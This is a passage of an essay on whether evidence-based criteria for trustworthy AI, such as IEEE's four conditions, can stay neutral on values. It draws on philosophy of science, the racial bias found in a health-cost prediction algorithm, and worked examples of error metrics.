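# Can evidential criteria for trustworthy AI avoid contested value choices?

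## The criteria, and what it would mean for them to be neutral

Courts, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people, and someone has to decide when a system deserves trust. People who disagree about ethics tend to disagree about that too. To get around this disagreement, some standards-setters have proposed using only evidential criteria, which are conditions that evidence can show a system meets: it works for its purpose, competent people run it, and someone is accountable for the results. If these criteria work as hoped, a police chief and a defence lawyer could look at the same test results and agree on whether to trust a system without first agreeing on what justice requires.

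That hope runs into an old argument in the philosophy of science about whether anyone can judge evidence without being influenced by moral or political values. The argument used to be mostly about scientists, but it now matters to engineers and regulators too, because standards bodies are turning evidential criteria into certificates and, in Europe, into harmonised standards. Products that meet these technical standards can be presumed to comply with the law.

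### Four conditions for informed trust

One worked-out version of the proposal is the law chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 2019 book by the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. The Initiative is part of IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association that also writes technical standards. The Initiative's law committee wrote the chapter. Its chair was Nicolas Economou, the chief executive of a company that uses AI to search documents for lawsuits. In a June 2019 talk, *Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems*, Economou described the gap the committee meant to fill. Researchers had measured how well software finds legal documents, others had looked for bias in the tools that judges consult on bail and sentencing, and bar associations had considered what AI meant for professional conduct. But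 by his account, nobody had offered a general framework that a judge, a legislator or an ordinary citizen could use, in any legal system or culture, to decide how far to trust AI in the law.

The committee thought that a society without good information about AI could either adopt it and do harm, or refuse it and keep human procedures that have their own biases and errors. IEEE's remedy for both is "informed trust", which rests on a reasoned evaluation of accurate information about how well a system works and how competent its operators are. IEEE compares this to the trust of an aeroplane passenger, who may know nothing about jet engines but has reason to believe that the aircraft and its crew have met certain standards. If the evidence is unfavourable, IEEE recommends distrust.

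Before choosing any conditions, the committee decided that each one had to be necessary for trust and that together they had to be sufficient. This is a strong demand, because anything left off the list, such as fairness, must either fall under a listed condition or be unnecessary for trust. The committee was not entirely consistent, since it later allowed that when a well-established measure shows a system to be effective, the other conditions may add to trust without being necessary to establish it.

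The set also had to apply worldwide while adapting to local culture. IEEE therefore stated the conditions at a high level without prescribing how to implement them, so that each society could choose policies that fit its own traditions, values and laws. People also had to be able to put the conditions into operation, which in practice means turning them into tests, procurement rules or certificates. Economou adds that the conditions had to cover the whole legal system and treat it as an institution accountable to the citizen, which kept the committee from writing another code of conduct for lawyers or judges.

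The first of the four conditions that survived is effectiveness, which means that adoption should rest on sound empirical evidence that a system is fit for its intended purpose. IEEE means more by this than passing a narrow technical test. In the committee's comparison, a weedkiller is effective only if it kills the weeds and spares the other plants, the person spraying and the wider environment. An evaluation of an AI system may likewise have to consider side effects on privacy, fairness or freedom from bias. Competence requires a system's creators to specify the skills and knowledge needed to operate it, and its operators to meet that specification, much as surgeons and pilots must qualify before they operate or fly.

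Accountability requires everyone involved, from design through purchase to operation and testing, to keep clear lines of responsibility for outcomes and stay open to inquiry. This is partly meant as a deterrent, since Economou expects careless design and casual adoption where nobody will have to answer for them. Transparency gives people with a stake in a system's results access to "pertinent and appropriate information" about it, with allowance for privacy, security and trade secrets. *Four Conditions for Building Trusted AI Systems*, a 2021 IEEE article by three committee members, instead defines both terms using wording from another part of the 2019 book. There, accountability means that a system provides an unambiguous rationale for all decisions, and transparency means that the basis of a particular decision is always discoverable. This version of accountability places the demand on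 the machine rather than on people and organisations, and it is much harder to meet.

The four conditions deliberately name no end that AI ought to serve. IEEE chose them "without taking a prior position" on where in the legal system AI is acceptable. It also declined to commit to one definition of fairness, doubting that a single definition would be desirable or feasible for all circumstances. It claimed that the conditions yield the information anyone would need to test a system against whatever fairness criterion they hold. The public would still have to debate how far to rely on AI, and the evidence was meant to inform that debate.

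*Trustworthy Evidence for Trustworthy Technology* (Matthews, Hedin and Canellas 2022), a paper for the law committee and IEEE's American policy arm, drew the division more sharply. It sorts questions about a system into three tiers. The top tier covers purposes and values, including human rights and well-being. The middle tier covers the four conditions under which a person could trust a system to serve those purposes and values. The bottom tier covers the evidence that a system meets the conditions. In the paper's example, a tool advises officials on whether an applicant is entitled to public benefits. The top-tier questions include whether the tool should be fair, and by what definition, but also which definition of accuracy to use and what level and distribution of errors to accept. So although Matthews, Hedin and Canellas defend the four conditions, they do not regard "accurate enough"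 as a purely technical matter.

Standards bodies need not divide the work this way. Another IEEE project, the 8000 working group, uses a method that gives an AI system seven separate trustworthiness scores, including one for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness and another for societal and environmental well-being. Its rating therefore includes ethical ends. The law committee kept such ends separate, on the upper tier, which makes its four conditions a good test of whether evidence can establish trustworthiness without ethics.

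### Why evidence looks like common ground

*Ethically Aligned Design* opens with Aristotle's idea of flourishing and then acknowledges Kantian, Shinto, Mohist, Confucian and Ubuntu ethics, among others. A committee writing for adherents of all these could hardly base its criteria on any one of them. Evidence looks like a better foundation because, as empiricists have long argued, observation can settle disagreements about facts but not about values. People who disagree about whether a program finds most of the relevant documents in an archive can take a sample and count, but they can't settle by experiment whether privacy matters more than public safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives this contrast as a reason for wanting science to be free of values: if observation cannot settle differences over values, then values have no place in the pursuit of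 empirical knowledge.

The committee could also point to a success in American litigation, where the parties have to search their own files for material that bears on the case. Lawyers used to do this page by page, until email made the collections too large and the cost prohibitive. By 2008 software could do much of the work, but lawyers hesitated to use it because they did not know whether it worked or whether a court would accept it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun studying such systems in 2006, and according to IEEE, its studies showed that some could score around 80% on two simple measures, recall and precision. In a follow-up study from 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that two automated systems outperformed human reviewers. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge, drew on that result in 2012 when he approved the use of AI for the task.

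This history supports the proposal because the two sides in a lawsuit want opposite things from a document search, and one has every reason to doubt the other's software, yet both can read the same percentages. Eileen Lach, a former general counsel of IEEE, and Economou compared these measures in Bloomberg Law to the crash-test ratings that American insurers give to cars, which buyers rely on without understanding how a factory makes a car safe. The earlier period also helps explain why effectiveness comes first on the list. When Economou presented the four conditions in 2019, he reminded lawyers who might wonder about that order that search systems had been unreliable not long before, National Magazine reported.

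But document search may be an unusually easy case. IEEE noted in 2019 that there was no comparable agreement on how to measure the effectiveness of tools that support sentencing. Lach and Economou also left open what kinds of evidence would prove that a system meets each condition, and which metrics and accreditations to use.

### Counting errors

Recall and precision are two of the terms used to describe how a system errs. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, 1,000 of which are relevant to a lawsuit. A program scores each document by how likely it is to be relevant, and flags every document that scores at or above a threshold. In the table, the counts for the higher threshold combine IEEE's own illustrations of recall and precision with an invented collection size. The counts for the lower threshold are all invented.

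| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and flagged | 700 | 900 |
| Relevant but missed (false negatives) | 300 | 100 |
| Irrelevant but flagged (false positives) | 350 | 1,800 |
| Irrelevant and left alone | 8,650 | 7,200 |
| Recall | 70% | 90% |
| Precision | 67% | 33% |

A false positive is a wrong alarm, and a false negative is a missed case. Recall is the share of real cases that the program finds, which is 700 out of 1,000 at the higher threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. At the higher threshold, the program raises 1,050 alarms, of which 700 are right and 350 are wrong, so its precision is 67%. The false positive rate is the number of wrong alarms divided by the number of cases that should have raised none. At the higher threshold it is 350 out of 9,000, or about 4%, compared with 20% at the lower threshold.

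Lowering the threshold finds 200 more relevant documents, and somebody then has to read 1,450 more irrelevant ones. A better program might reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold of a given program reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

"Threshold" can also mean the standard that a whole system must reach before anyone accepts it. If a court requires a recall of at least 75%, the program in the table fails at its higher setting and passes at its lower one. According to IEEE, lawyers broadly agree that recall and precision are important measures of a document search, but they disagree on the values a search must reach. The committee thought this disagreement was good because the right level depends on the facts of each dispute.

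How much an error matters depends on where the system is used. A false positive in a document search wastes some of a lawyer's time. In criminal justice, IEEE uses "false positive" for someone the authorities wrongly investigate or sentence, and "false negative" for someone they should have pursued but did not. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

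### Epistemic values and the value-free ideal

Everyone in the philosophical debate accepts that scientists need values of some kind. For example, a researcher drawing a curve through scattered measurements has to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, since a complicated curve will pass closer to the points but a simple one will be easier to state and use. That is a value judgement, but most philosophers regard it as harmless because they take accuracy and simplicity to be signs that a theory is true. Such values are called epistemic (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers "cognitive"), and they also include consistency with accepted theories and explanatory power. Non-epistemic values are moral, political or practical, such as justice, safety or the protection of nature. They may give people excellent reasons to want a claim to be true, but on the traditional view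 they give no reason to believe it.

According to the value-free ideal, non-epistemic values should play no part in judging what the evidence supports. Following Max Weber, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four stages at which values might enter science: choosing a research problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis on that evidence, and using the results. Almost everyone agrees that values influence the first and last stages. For example, a government may fund cancer research to help cancer patients, and no defender of the ideal will object. The ideal applies only to the two middle stages, where it requires scientists to keep the influence of non-epistemic values as small as they can. Whether they could eliminate that influence, even in principle, is a separate question, and someone may deny that they could and still think the ideal worth striving for.

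A judgement that an AI system works passes through similar stages. Someone chooses the purpose, someone picks the metrics and test data and runs the tests, someone decides that the results are good enough to call the system effective, and then a court or an agency puts it to use. On the value-free ideal, only evidence and epistemic values should settle the two middle stages. The ideal doesn't fit this case perfectly, because a criterion for trust is a rule for action as well as a way of finding something out. A court that has to decide this month whether to use a tool can't leave the question open, as scientists sometimes can with a hypothesis.

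### Four things that "neutral" can mean

Someone who calls an evidential criterion neutral may be making any of four claims, each with different arguments for and against it.

In the most demanding sense, a neutral criterion is free of non-epistemic values. One example is the requirement that a program give the same output whenever it processes the same file. Anyone can check this by running the program repeatedly, without judging what is harmful or fair. Whoever wrote the requirement presumably had practical reasons for caring about repeatability, but the value-free ideal permits those, since it allows people to use their values in choosing a question, though not in answering it.

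A criterion can also be conditionally neutral, meaning that whether a system meets it is a question of fact once somebody has stated the purpose, the weights of the errors and the threshold. Suppose a judge orders a company to find at least 75% of the relevant documents in its files. Another judge might have asked for 60% or 90%, because the figure reflects a view of how much expense the dispute justifies. But once the order is made, a judge who would have chosen a different figure can still confirm whether the search reached 75%, leaving sampling error aside. IEEE similarly holds that developers and operators should be able to measure how well a system performs, while courts should decide what score a party must show. In a small case, proving a high score may cost too much relative to the stakes, while in a securities fraud that affects thousands of people, a court might demand a very high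 score whatever it costs to prove.

Common acceptability differs in that the criterion does contain a value judgement, but one that people with opposed ethical views can all accept. Crash-test ratings, for example, assume that injuries to the people in a car are bad, a moral judgement that a libertarian, a socialist and a Confucian can all accept when choosing a car. Whether a criterion is commonly acceptable depends on people's views, so testing the AI system can't establish it. It may also depend on how specific the criterion is. Most people would accept that a benefits tool should be fair, but many would disagree on the follow-up question that Matthews and colleagues ask, "on what definition of fairness?"

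The most modest claim is that the criterion's value choices are stated openly. Suppose a benefits agency publishes that its screening tool treats one wrongful refusal as being as bad as five wrongful payments. A fraud investigator may find the ratio too generous and a welfare lawyer may find it too harsh, but both know what they object to and whom to take it up with. If the agency's programmers had built in the same ratio without telling anyone, it would have been a smuggled value choice, meaning a contestable value judgement that shapes a verdict although no one has stated or defended it. The 2021 article from IEEE makes a similar complaint, arguing that programmers too often resolve trade-offs behind the scenes without input from the people affected. It proposes that the processes for defining standards should themselves be transparent.

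Some of these claims can be true of a criterion while others are false. For example, a landlord could announce a rule against tenants with children, and a tester could measure exactly how reliably a piece of software applies it. The criterion would be conditionally neutral and fully disclosed, but a great many people would find it repugnant. A crash-test rating can be acceptable to nearly everyone even if no one writes down the moral assumption behind it. So a critic who finds a value judgement in an evidential criterion has refuted only the claim that it is value-free, not the other three. Those three are the ones that matter to the IEEE committee, because its division of work between developers and courts requires conditional neutrality, and its aim of writing for every legal culture requires common acceptability.

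## Effective at what? Choosing the purpose and its proxy

The first of IEEE's conditions is that a system is fit for its intended purpose, so effectiveness has to be judged against a purpose. Software that predicts which patients will run up the largest bills next year may, with the same error rate, work well for an insurer drawing up a budget and badly for a nurse trying to find the sickest people on her list.

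Before anyone can test the software, somebody has to choose its purpose. Then somebody, often a different person, has to choose a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about. Hospital records contain bills, diagnoses and blood tests but no direct measure of need, so a developer has to choose one of these, or some mixture, for the software to predict. Similarly, courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show only who was arrested again.

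### The health-cost algorithm

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to choose which patients to enrol. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Researchers usually study commercial software from the outside, but this team had the software's inputs, its predictions, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

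The team compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 white patients, all in primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to produce a risk score for the next. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for their patients who scored above the 55th.

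To look for bias, the team asked whether the scores were calibrated across race, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have the same average outcome. Where R is the score and Y is the outcome, calibration requires that

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The software did well when Y was medical spending but badly when Y was health. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and care for white patients cost $4,995, and the figures were also close among the highest scorers. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

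Both results can be true because the software's makers trained it to predict total spending, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the gap was $1,801 a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack transport or time off work. The team also points to research on Black patients' distrust of the health system and on doctors' perceptions of Black patients. The team concluded that, given the gap, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

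The team then estimated how much this affected who got help. In a simulation, they swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new algorithms that differed only in their target. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (which the team took to be the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest.

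| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm does best on the outcome it was built to predict, so nobody can say which of the three is most effective without first choosing an outcome to judge them by. The differences in performance are also fairly small, so a buyer who looked only at ordinary measures of accuracy would have had little warning that changing the predicted outcome could nearly double the share of Black patients.

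When the team contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients from its national data. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then changed only the target, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

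In one way this was a success for evidence. Whether spending tracks illness equally well in Black and white patients is a question of fact, and the company reached the same answer as its critics despite having good reason to hope for a different one. But the finding counts against the software only for someone who wants it to track illness. An administrator who wanted to forecast spending could accept the same data and see no need to change the software.

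Later researchers have developed procedures based on the episode. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) has evaluators ask whether the target is "an appropriate proxy" for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a tool that compares possible targets on a small sample (here, 1,024 patients) to help a developer choose the least biased one. Both are useful to a developer who already knows what the proxy should track, but neither provides a way to determine that.

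The difficulty remains even when a formula is meant to predict spending itself. The American government pays private Medicare Advantage insurance plans using a formula that adjusts for their members' expected costs. *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports two methods that meet fairer spending targets for minority groups without predicting less accurately. The researchers tested the methods on data from more than 4.3 million people, but somebody still had to decide what level of spending would be fair.

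### Thick concepts and mixed claims

Part of the trouble is that when we call someone healthy, we describe the state of their body and also say that the state is good. Philosophers call words like "healthy" thick concepts, in contrast to thin ones like "good" and "right", which evaluate without describing much. "Open-minded" is also thick, since to call someone open-minded is to describe how they respond to new evidence and to praise them for it.

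In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova (2018) calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it makes an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists have measured well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, as satisfaction with one's life, and as good functioning. A tortured artist who wholeheartedly endorses her life can't score well on the first measure, and someone who complains constantly can't score well on the second, however well their lives are going by other measures. The choice of measure therefore rules out some findings before researchers collect any data.

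"This software finds the patients with the greatest health needs" is also a mixed claim. Counting chronic conditions measures need more directly than counting dollars, but a plain count gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure, and it can rank a patient with one crippling illness below a patient with three mild ones. People may agree on much of the weighting, since hardly anyone thinks heart failure is the lesser problem. They are more likely to disagree when a programme with few places has to rank severe depression against badly controlled diabetes, or a young patient's need against an old one's.

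More data would not remove the value judgement. Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from cases of inductive risk, which arise only when the evidence is uncertain. A researcher who knew every fact about a patient's body and mind would still need a view of what it means to be well.

Alexandrova worries about two dangers. "Imposition" happens when scientists build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. "Inattention" happens when scientists don't notice that they have made a value judgement, which is how many value choices get smuggled in. She recalls a British Treasury economist telling a civil servant that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" The health-cost algorithm looks like a case of inattention. A target that everyone in the industry used had roughly the effect of treating a Black patient's illness as less important, though nobody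 seems to have decided that it was.

### What a benchmark score can support

AI developers usually use benchmarks to show what their systems can do. A benchmark combines test data with a metric so that people can compare systems on the same tasks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that benchmarks face the problem of thick concepts because intelligence, which they are meant to measure, is itself a thick concept. "Intelligence" is a term of praise that also purports to describe what someone can do, and people disagree, across and within cultures, about which abilities it includes.

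Some psychologists have tried to avoid this disagreement by using statistics. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single hidden factor, *g*, to explain why. Defining intelligence as *g* would remove the need to debate what it means. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability, and that someone still has to decide why it matters. They add that researchers have long worried that *g* may vary with the tasks in the test. Psychologists defend IQ tests by pointing out that scores predict health, education and success at work, which are outcomes people value.

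Benchmark designers make similar choices. SuperGLUE, a test of "general-purpose language understanding", averages a system's results on eight language tasks, so its designers had to choose the tasks and decide to weight them equally. HELM, a later benchmark, includes a test of whether models can detect toxic language, and its designers call their tasks and metrics contested social constructs. Designers also have to decide what a score should predict outside the test, such as whether it should predict how well a system works for speakers of non-American English. Once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers put money and effort into the kinds of system that do well on it, which makes the original choices hard to undo.

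Many of these choices may not be contested on moral grounds. Critics of SuperGLUE quoted by Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li suspect that its designers chose tasks largely for convenience, and few people have strong ethical views about sentence-matching exercises. A choice can have moral consequences even if nobody disputes it, so the argument is stronger against the claim that benchmarks are value-free than against the claim that people with opposed values could accept them. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves allow a limited neutrality, since they think researchers should use only epistemic values to judge the results once they have settled the background questions about tasks and validity.

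Validity theory, which psychologists developed to work out what test scores mean, gives a more exact account of where those background questions come in. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply it to machine learning. They start with what a benchmark computes, which is a system's average error on the test cases:

error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of cases, xᵢ is the information about case i, f(xᵢ) is the system's prediction, yᵢ is the recorded answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the two. This average is a good estimate of how the system would do on new cases of the same kind if the test cases are numerous, independent of the system, and sampled independently from a single population.

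None of those conditions concerns whether y is the right thing to predict. Concluding more than "this system predicts y well" requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M and the assumptions A together support the inference I. They ask researchers to define the inference they want to draw, specify the conditions that would make it valid, give evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

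The health-cost algorithm fits this scheme well. M was an accurate prediction of spending, and I was the conclusion that the software found the patients with the greatest needs. To infer I from M, a hospital had to assume that spending reflects need equally well in Black and white patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues produced strong evidence that it doesn't. Following the four steps would have exposed this bad assumption and forced the hospital to narrow its conclusion to "this software predicts spending". The hospital would still have had to decide for itself that it wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs.

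### The conditional defence

Defenders of neutrality can accept nearly all of this. In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, Max Weber argued that an empirical science can establish whether a given means will achieve an end, what else it will bring about, and whether people's various ends are compatible, but not which ends they should have. John Stuart Mill had said much the same in his *System of Logic*, in a passage that Alexandrova quotes. He wrote that the scientist shows which means are most effective, but that whether the ends are worth pursuing is "no part of his business". Effectiveness is a relation between means and ends, so on this view evidence can settle whether something is effective, provided that someone else supplies the end.

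The American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the defence its most useful form in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961). He was answering the charge that social scientists can't be neutral because their values colour their findings and control how they assess evidence. Nagel distinguished appraising something from estimating how far it meets a given standard. A physiologist who counts an animal's red blood cells and reports that it is anaemic has estimated how closely it fits a standard description. If she adds that anaemia is bad for the animal, she has also appraised its condition. Nagel allowed that the two are often hard to separate in practice, but he thought scientists could estimate without appraising.

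Alexandrova turns this into a recipe for rewriting mixed claims. The scientist moves the disputed definition into an "if" clause, so "Long commutes lower well-being" becomes "If well-being is satisfaction with one's life, then long commutes lower it." In the hospital case, the claim becomes "If need is the number of active chronic conditions, then the third algorithm finds more of it than the first." This claim is conditionally neutral because someone who thinks it uses a poor definition of need can still check it and agree that it is true.

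The defence also leaves people free to reject a system that passes, as they might reject the landlord's software. Franco (2024), in *A Historical Perspective on Values*, explains that mid-century defenders of neutrality, including Nagel, held that value judgements do not follow from scientific statements.

Alexandrova nonetheless thinks scientists should keep their mixed claims. Someone has to choose what goes into the "if" clause, and she doubts that scientists can avoid the choice. They could use the community's own definition, but members of a community disagree. They could test every definition, but there are too many, including one that equates well-being with knowledge of God. Or they could leave the definition to philosophers or voters and handle only the facts. She finds this last proposal the most plausible, but objects that value judgements come up throughout a study, so scientists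 would have to keep going back to the philosophers. She also thinks it wastes what scientists have learned. For example, developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what happens to orphans in institutions.

Holroyd (2023), in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, defends the rewriting. In his example, an economist measures social class by asking people which class they belong to, and finds that it correlates with saving. If she reports only that class correlates with saving, a colleague who defines class by occupation may borrow the result and draw a false conclusion. Spelling out the definition prevents this and may prompt someone to test the other definitions. Holroyd adds that the economist can still argue for her definition elsewhere in the paper, so her expertise need not go to waste. But he agrees with Alexandrova that values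 went into choosing the definition, and that the rewriting "just pushes them one step back".

For tests of AI systems, Holroyd seems right about the wording. A buyer is better off being told the target than being told only that the software works. But Alexandrova's point about recurring judgements is harder to answer. If a hospital board decides that the programme's purpose is to reduce avoidable costs, somebody still has to decide which costs are avoidable. Obermeyer and colleagues counted emergency visits and hospital stays, which is sensible, though no programme could have prevented all of them. A stricter definition would require a doctor to judge what good care could have prevented, and perhaps someone to judge how much the hospital should expect patients to do for themselves. Each new definition can go into the "if" clause too, but a board that approves a one-sentence purpose is unlikely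 to review them all.

### When the purpose is vague, plural or set by the seller

The conditional defence works best when someone with the authority to set a precise purpose has done so, as when a judge orders a company to find 75% of the relevant documents. Many purposes are vaguer. The health-cost software was supposed to find patients with "complex health needs", and the team could reasonably have used any of its three targets to represent that phrase. If the client never says which it means, the developer fills in the "if" clause by choosing a target. In this case, that choice changed the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 26.7%.

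A system can also have more than one purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues thought it was reasonable to predict costs, because the programme did aim in part to save money. A health system that wants both to save money and to help its sickest patients has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The manufacturer and the researchers tried, as a remedy, an index that combined health with cost, and any such index needs weights. Evidence can show what happens under each set of weights, but a finance director and a community nurse might prefer different weights after seeing the same results.

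The study did not name the software, but ICD10monitor's *A Tyranny of Algorithms*, an article in the American health-care trade press, identified it as Optum's Impact Pro. On a sales page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, Optum offers to identify the people "who will benefit most" from health management programmes. Benefit differs from both need and cost, since some patients may be too ill for extra appointments to help them much. Measuring it would require estimating how far the programme would change each patient's health. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems get around this hard problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. So the software predicted cost as a proxy for need, which was itself a proxy for benefit.

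A seller in this position could state a narrow purpose, pass an honest test of it, and leave the buyer to assume the broader one. This may happen even if the seller doesn't intend it. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A certificate of effectiveness based on that comparison would have been correct, but a hospital could have learned very little from it about whether the software could find its sickest patients. Optum now offers a choice of targets. It describes a risk engine with models for future cost, hospital admissions and avoidable emergency visits, so a buyer who knows what it wants can ask for it.

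Who sets the purpose also matters to philosophers who define trustworthiness in terms of function. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets obligations that come from its function. This idea is attractive to standards-setters because it explains how a machine with no intentions or conscience can be trustworthy, and it ties trust to something engineers can test. It also closely fits IEEE's condition of effectiveness. But whether a system meets its obligations depends on which function it has. The health-cost software did what it should if its function was to predict spending, but it failed in many cases if its function was to find the sickest patients. One could identify the function from the maker's intentions, the buyer's contract, or whatever use keeps hospitals paying for the product, and these sources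 may differ.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, finds a similar dependence on function in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act ties its checks on high-risk systems to their "intended purpose", defined as the use the provider intends. Ferrario proposes describing a system by what it is designed to do and by a "trustworthiness profile", a list of requirements, such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, that determine when it counts as working properly in its context.

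People can dispute such a profile even when they agree on every measurement, as one of Ferrario's examples shows. A vendor offers two equally accurate face-recognition systems for airport border control, but one is faster and the vendor charges much more for it. The authorities argue that the two are the same product for their purposes, since passengers have to queue anyway. The vendor replies that the faster system scores higher on an index of "operational adequacy" that the vendor devised. Further tests would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether speed is part of the job. Ferrario recommends that providers report intended purposes more precisely and in a form that others can test. That would have revealed the disagreement before anyone signed a contract, but the authorities and the vendor would still have had to settle whose description of the job to use, and the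 passengers would not have been consulted on either description.

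## Choosing metrics and test data

Evaluators still have choices to make after everyone agrees on a purpose. Suppose a health service wants software that examines photographs of moles and picks out people who may have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, for a dermatologist to see. Nobody disputes the purpose, and the target is hardly a proxy, since a biopsy can usually show whether a mole is malignant. But the evaluator has to choose a metric that turns thousands of right and wrong answers into a score, and also whom to test the software on. Either choice can change which product ranks first.

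### Three systems and a break-even point

In this invented example, 100 people out of 10,000 have melanoma. System A finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 990 other people. System B finds 80 and wrongly flags 99. System C never flags anyone.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 95 | 80 | 0 |
| Melanomas missed | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Other people flagged | 990 | 99 | 0 |
| Other people left alone | 8,910 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
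| Accuracy | 90.05% | 98.81% | 99.00% |
| Recall | 95% | 80% | 0% |
| Precision | 8.8% | 44.7% | undefined |
| F1 | 16.0% | 57.3% | 0% |

Accuracy, in the narrow statistical sense, is the share of all answers that are right, so A scores (95 + 8,910) / 10,000. F1 combines recall and precision into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A ranks first on recall, B on precision and F1, and C on accuracy, although C is useless. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) begin *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* with a real app whose maker claimed 99.8% accuracy at detecting melanoma. They point out that software that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well in the general population.

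One way to choose between the systems is to decide how bad each kind of error is. Let a missed melanoma count as much as *w* false alarms. The total harm, measured in false alarms, is then:

- A: 5*w* + 990
- B: 20*w* + 99
- C: 100*w*

Moving from B to A prevents 15 missed melanomas and adds 891 false alarms. A therefore does less harm than B only if 15*w* is greater than 891, so a missed melanoma must count as more than about 59 false alarms. C does the least harm only if *w* is below about 1.24. Accuracy counts the two errors as equally bad, which sets *w* at 1, so C scores highest.

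Other metrics contain weights that are harder to see. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas found and the share of people without melanoma who are not flagged. A scores 92.5%, B 89.5% and C 50%. Because the example has 99 people without melanoma for every person with it, balanced accuracy counts one missed melanoma as much as 99 false alarms. An evaluator who chose it only to keep the healthy majority from dominating the score would have set *w* at 99, perhaps without noticing.

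Evidence can help in choosing *w*. A health service could find out how many people with missed melanomas come back in time for treatment, and how many false alarms end in a biopsy and a scar. But it would still have to weigh a few deaths against many weeks of anxiety and unnecessary appointments, and people who agree on all the medical facts may weigh them differently.

### Selecting and combining metrics

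The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not name a metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the Act uses "accuracy" broadly, to mean how well a system performs its task. Providers must list and justify the metrics they used. The paper calls such decisions "techno-normative" because a developer has to make a judgement about harm and then express it technically. It examines how developers select, combine and measure metrics before they decide what score is good enough.

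On selection, the paper considers multiplying the penalty for one type of error by a factor, much like *w*. It objects that even assuming such a factor exists is a moral position, since it implies that a patient's death can be weighed against a health system's efficiency. This objection is deeper than disagreement about the number, because someone who thinks that no quantity of wasted appointments is as bad as a death will reject the whole calculation.

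The health service still has to make a choice, despite this objection. If it buys B, it accepts 15 more missed melanomas in exchange for 891 fewer false alarms, whether or not anyone had a ratio in mind. If its dermatologists can see only 200 people, it can't use A, which would send them 1,085. But then whoever decided how many dermatologists to employ has done the weighing instead.

Combining metrics makes the weights harder to follow. The F-score has a general version with a setting, β, that controls how much recall matters relative to precision:

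Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

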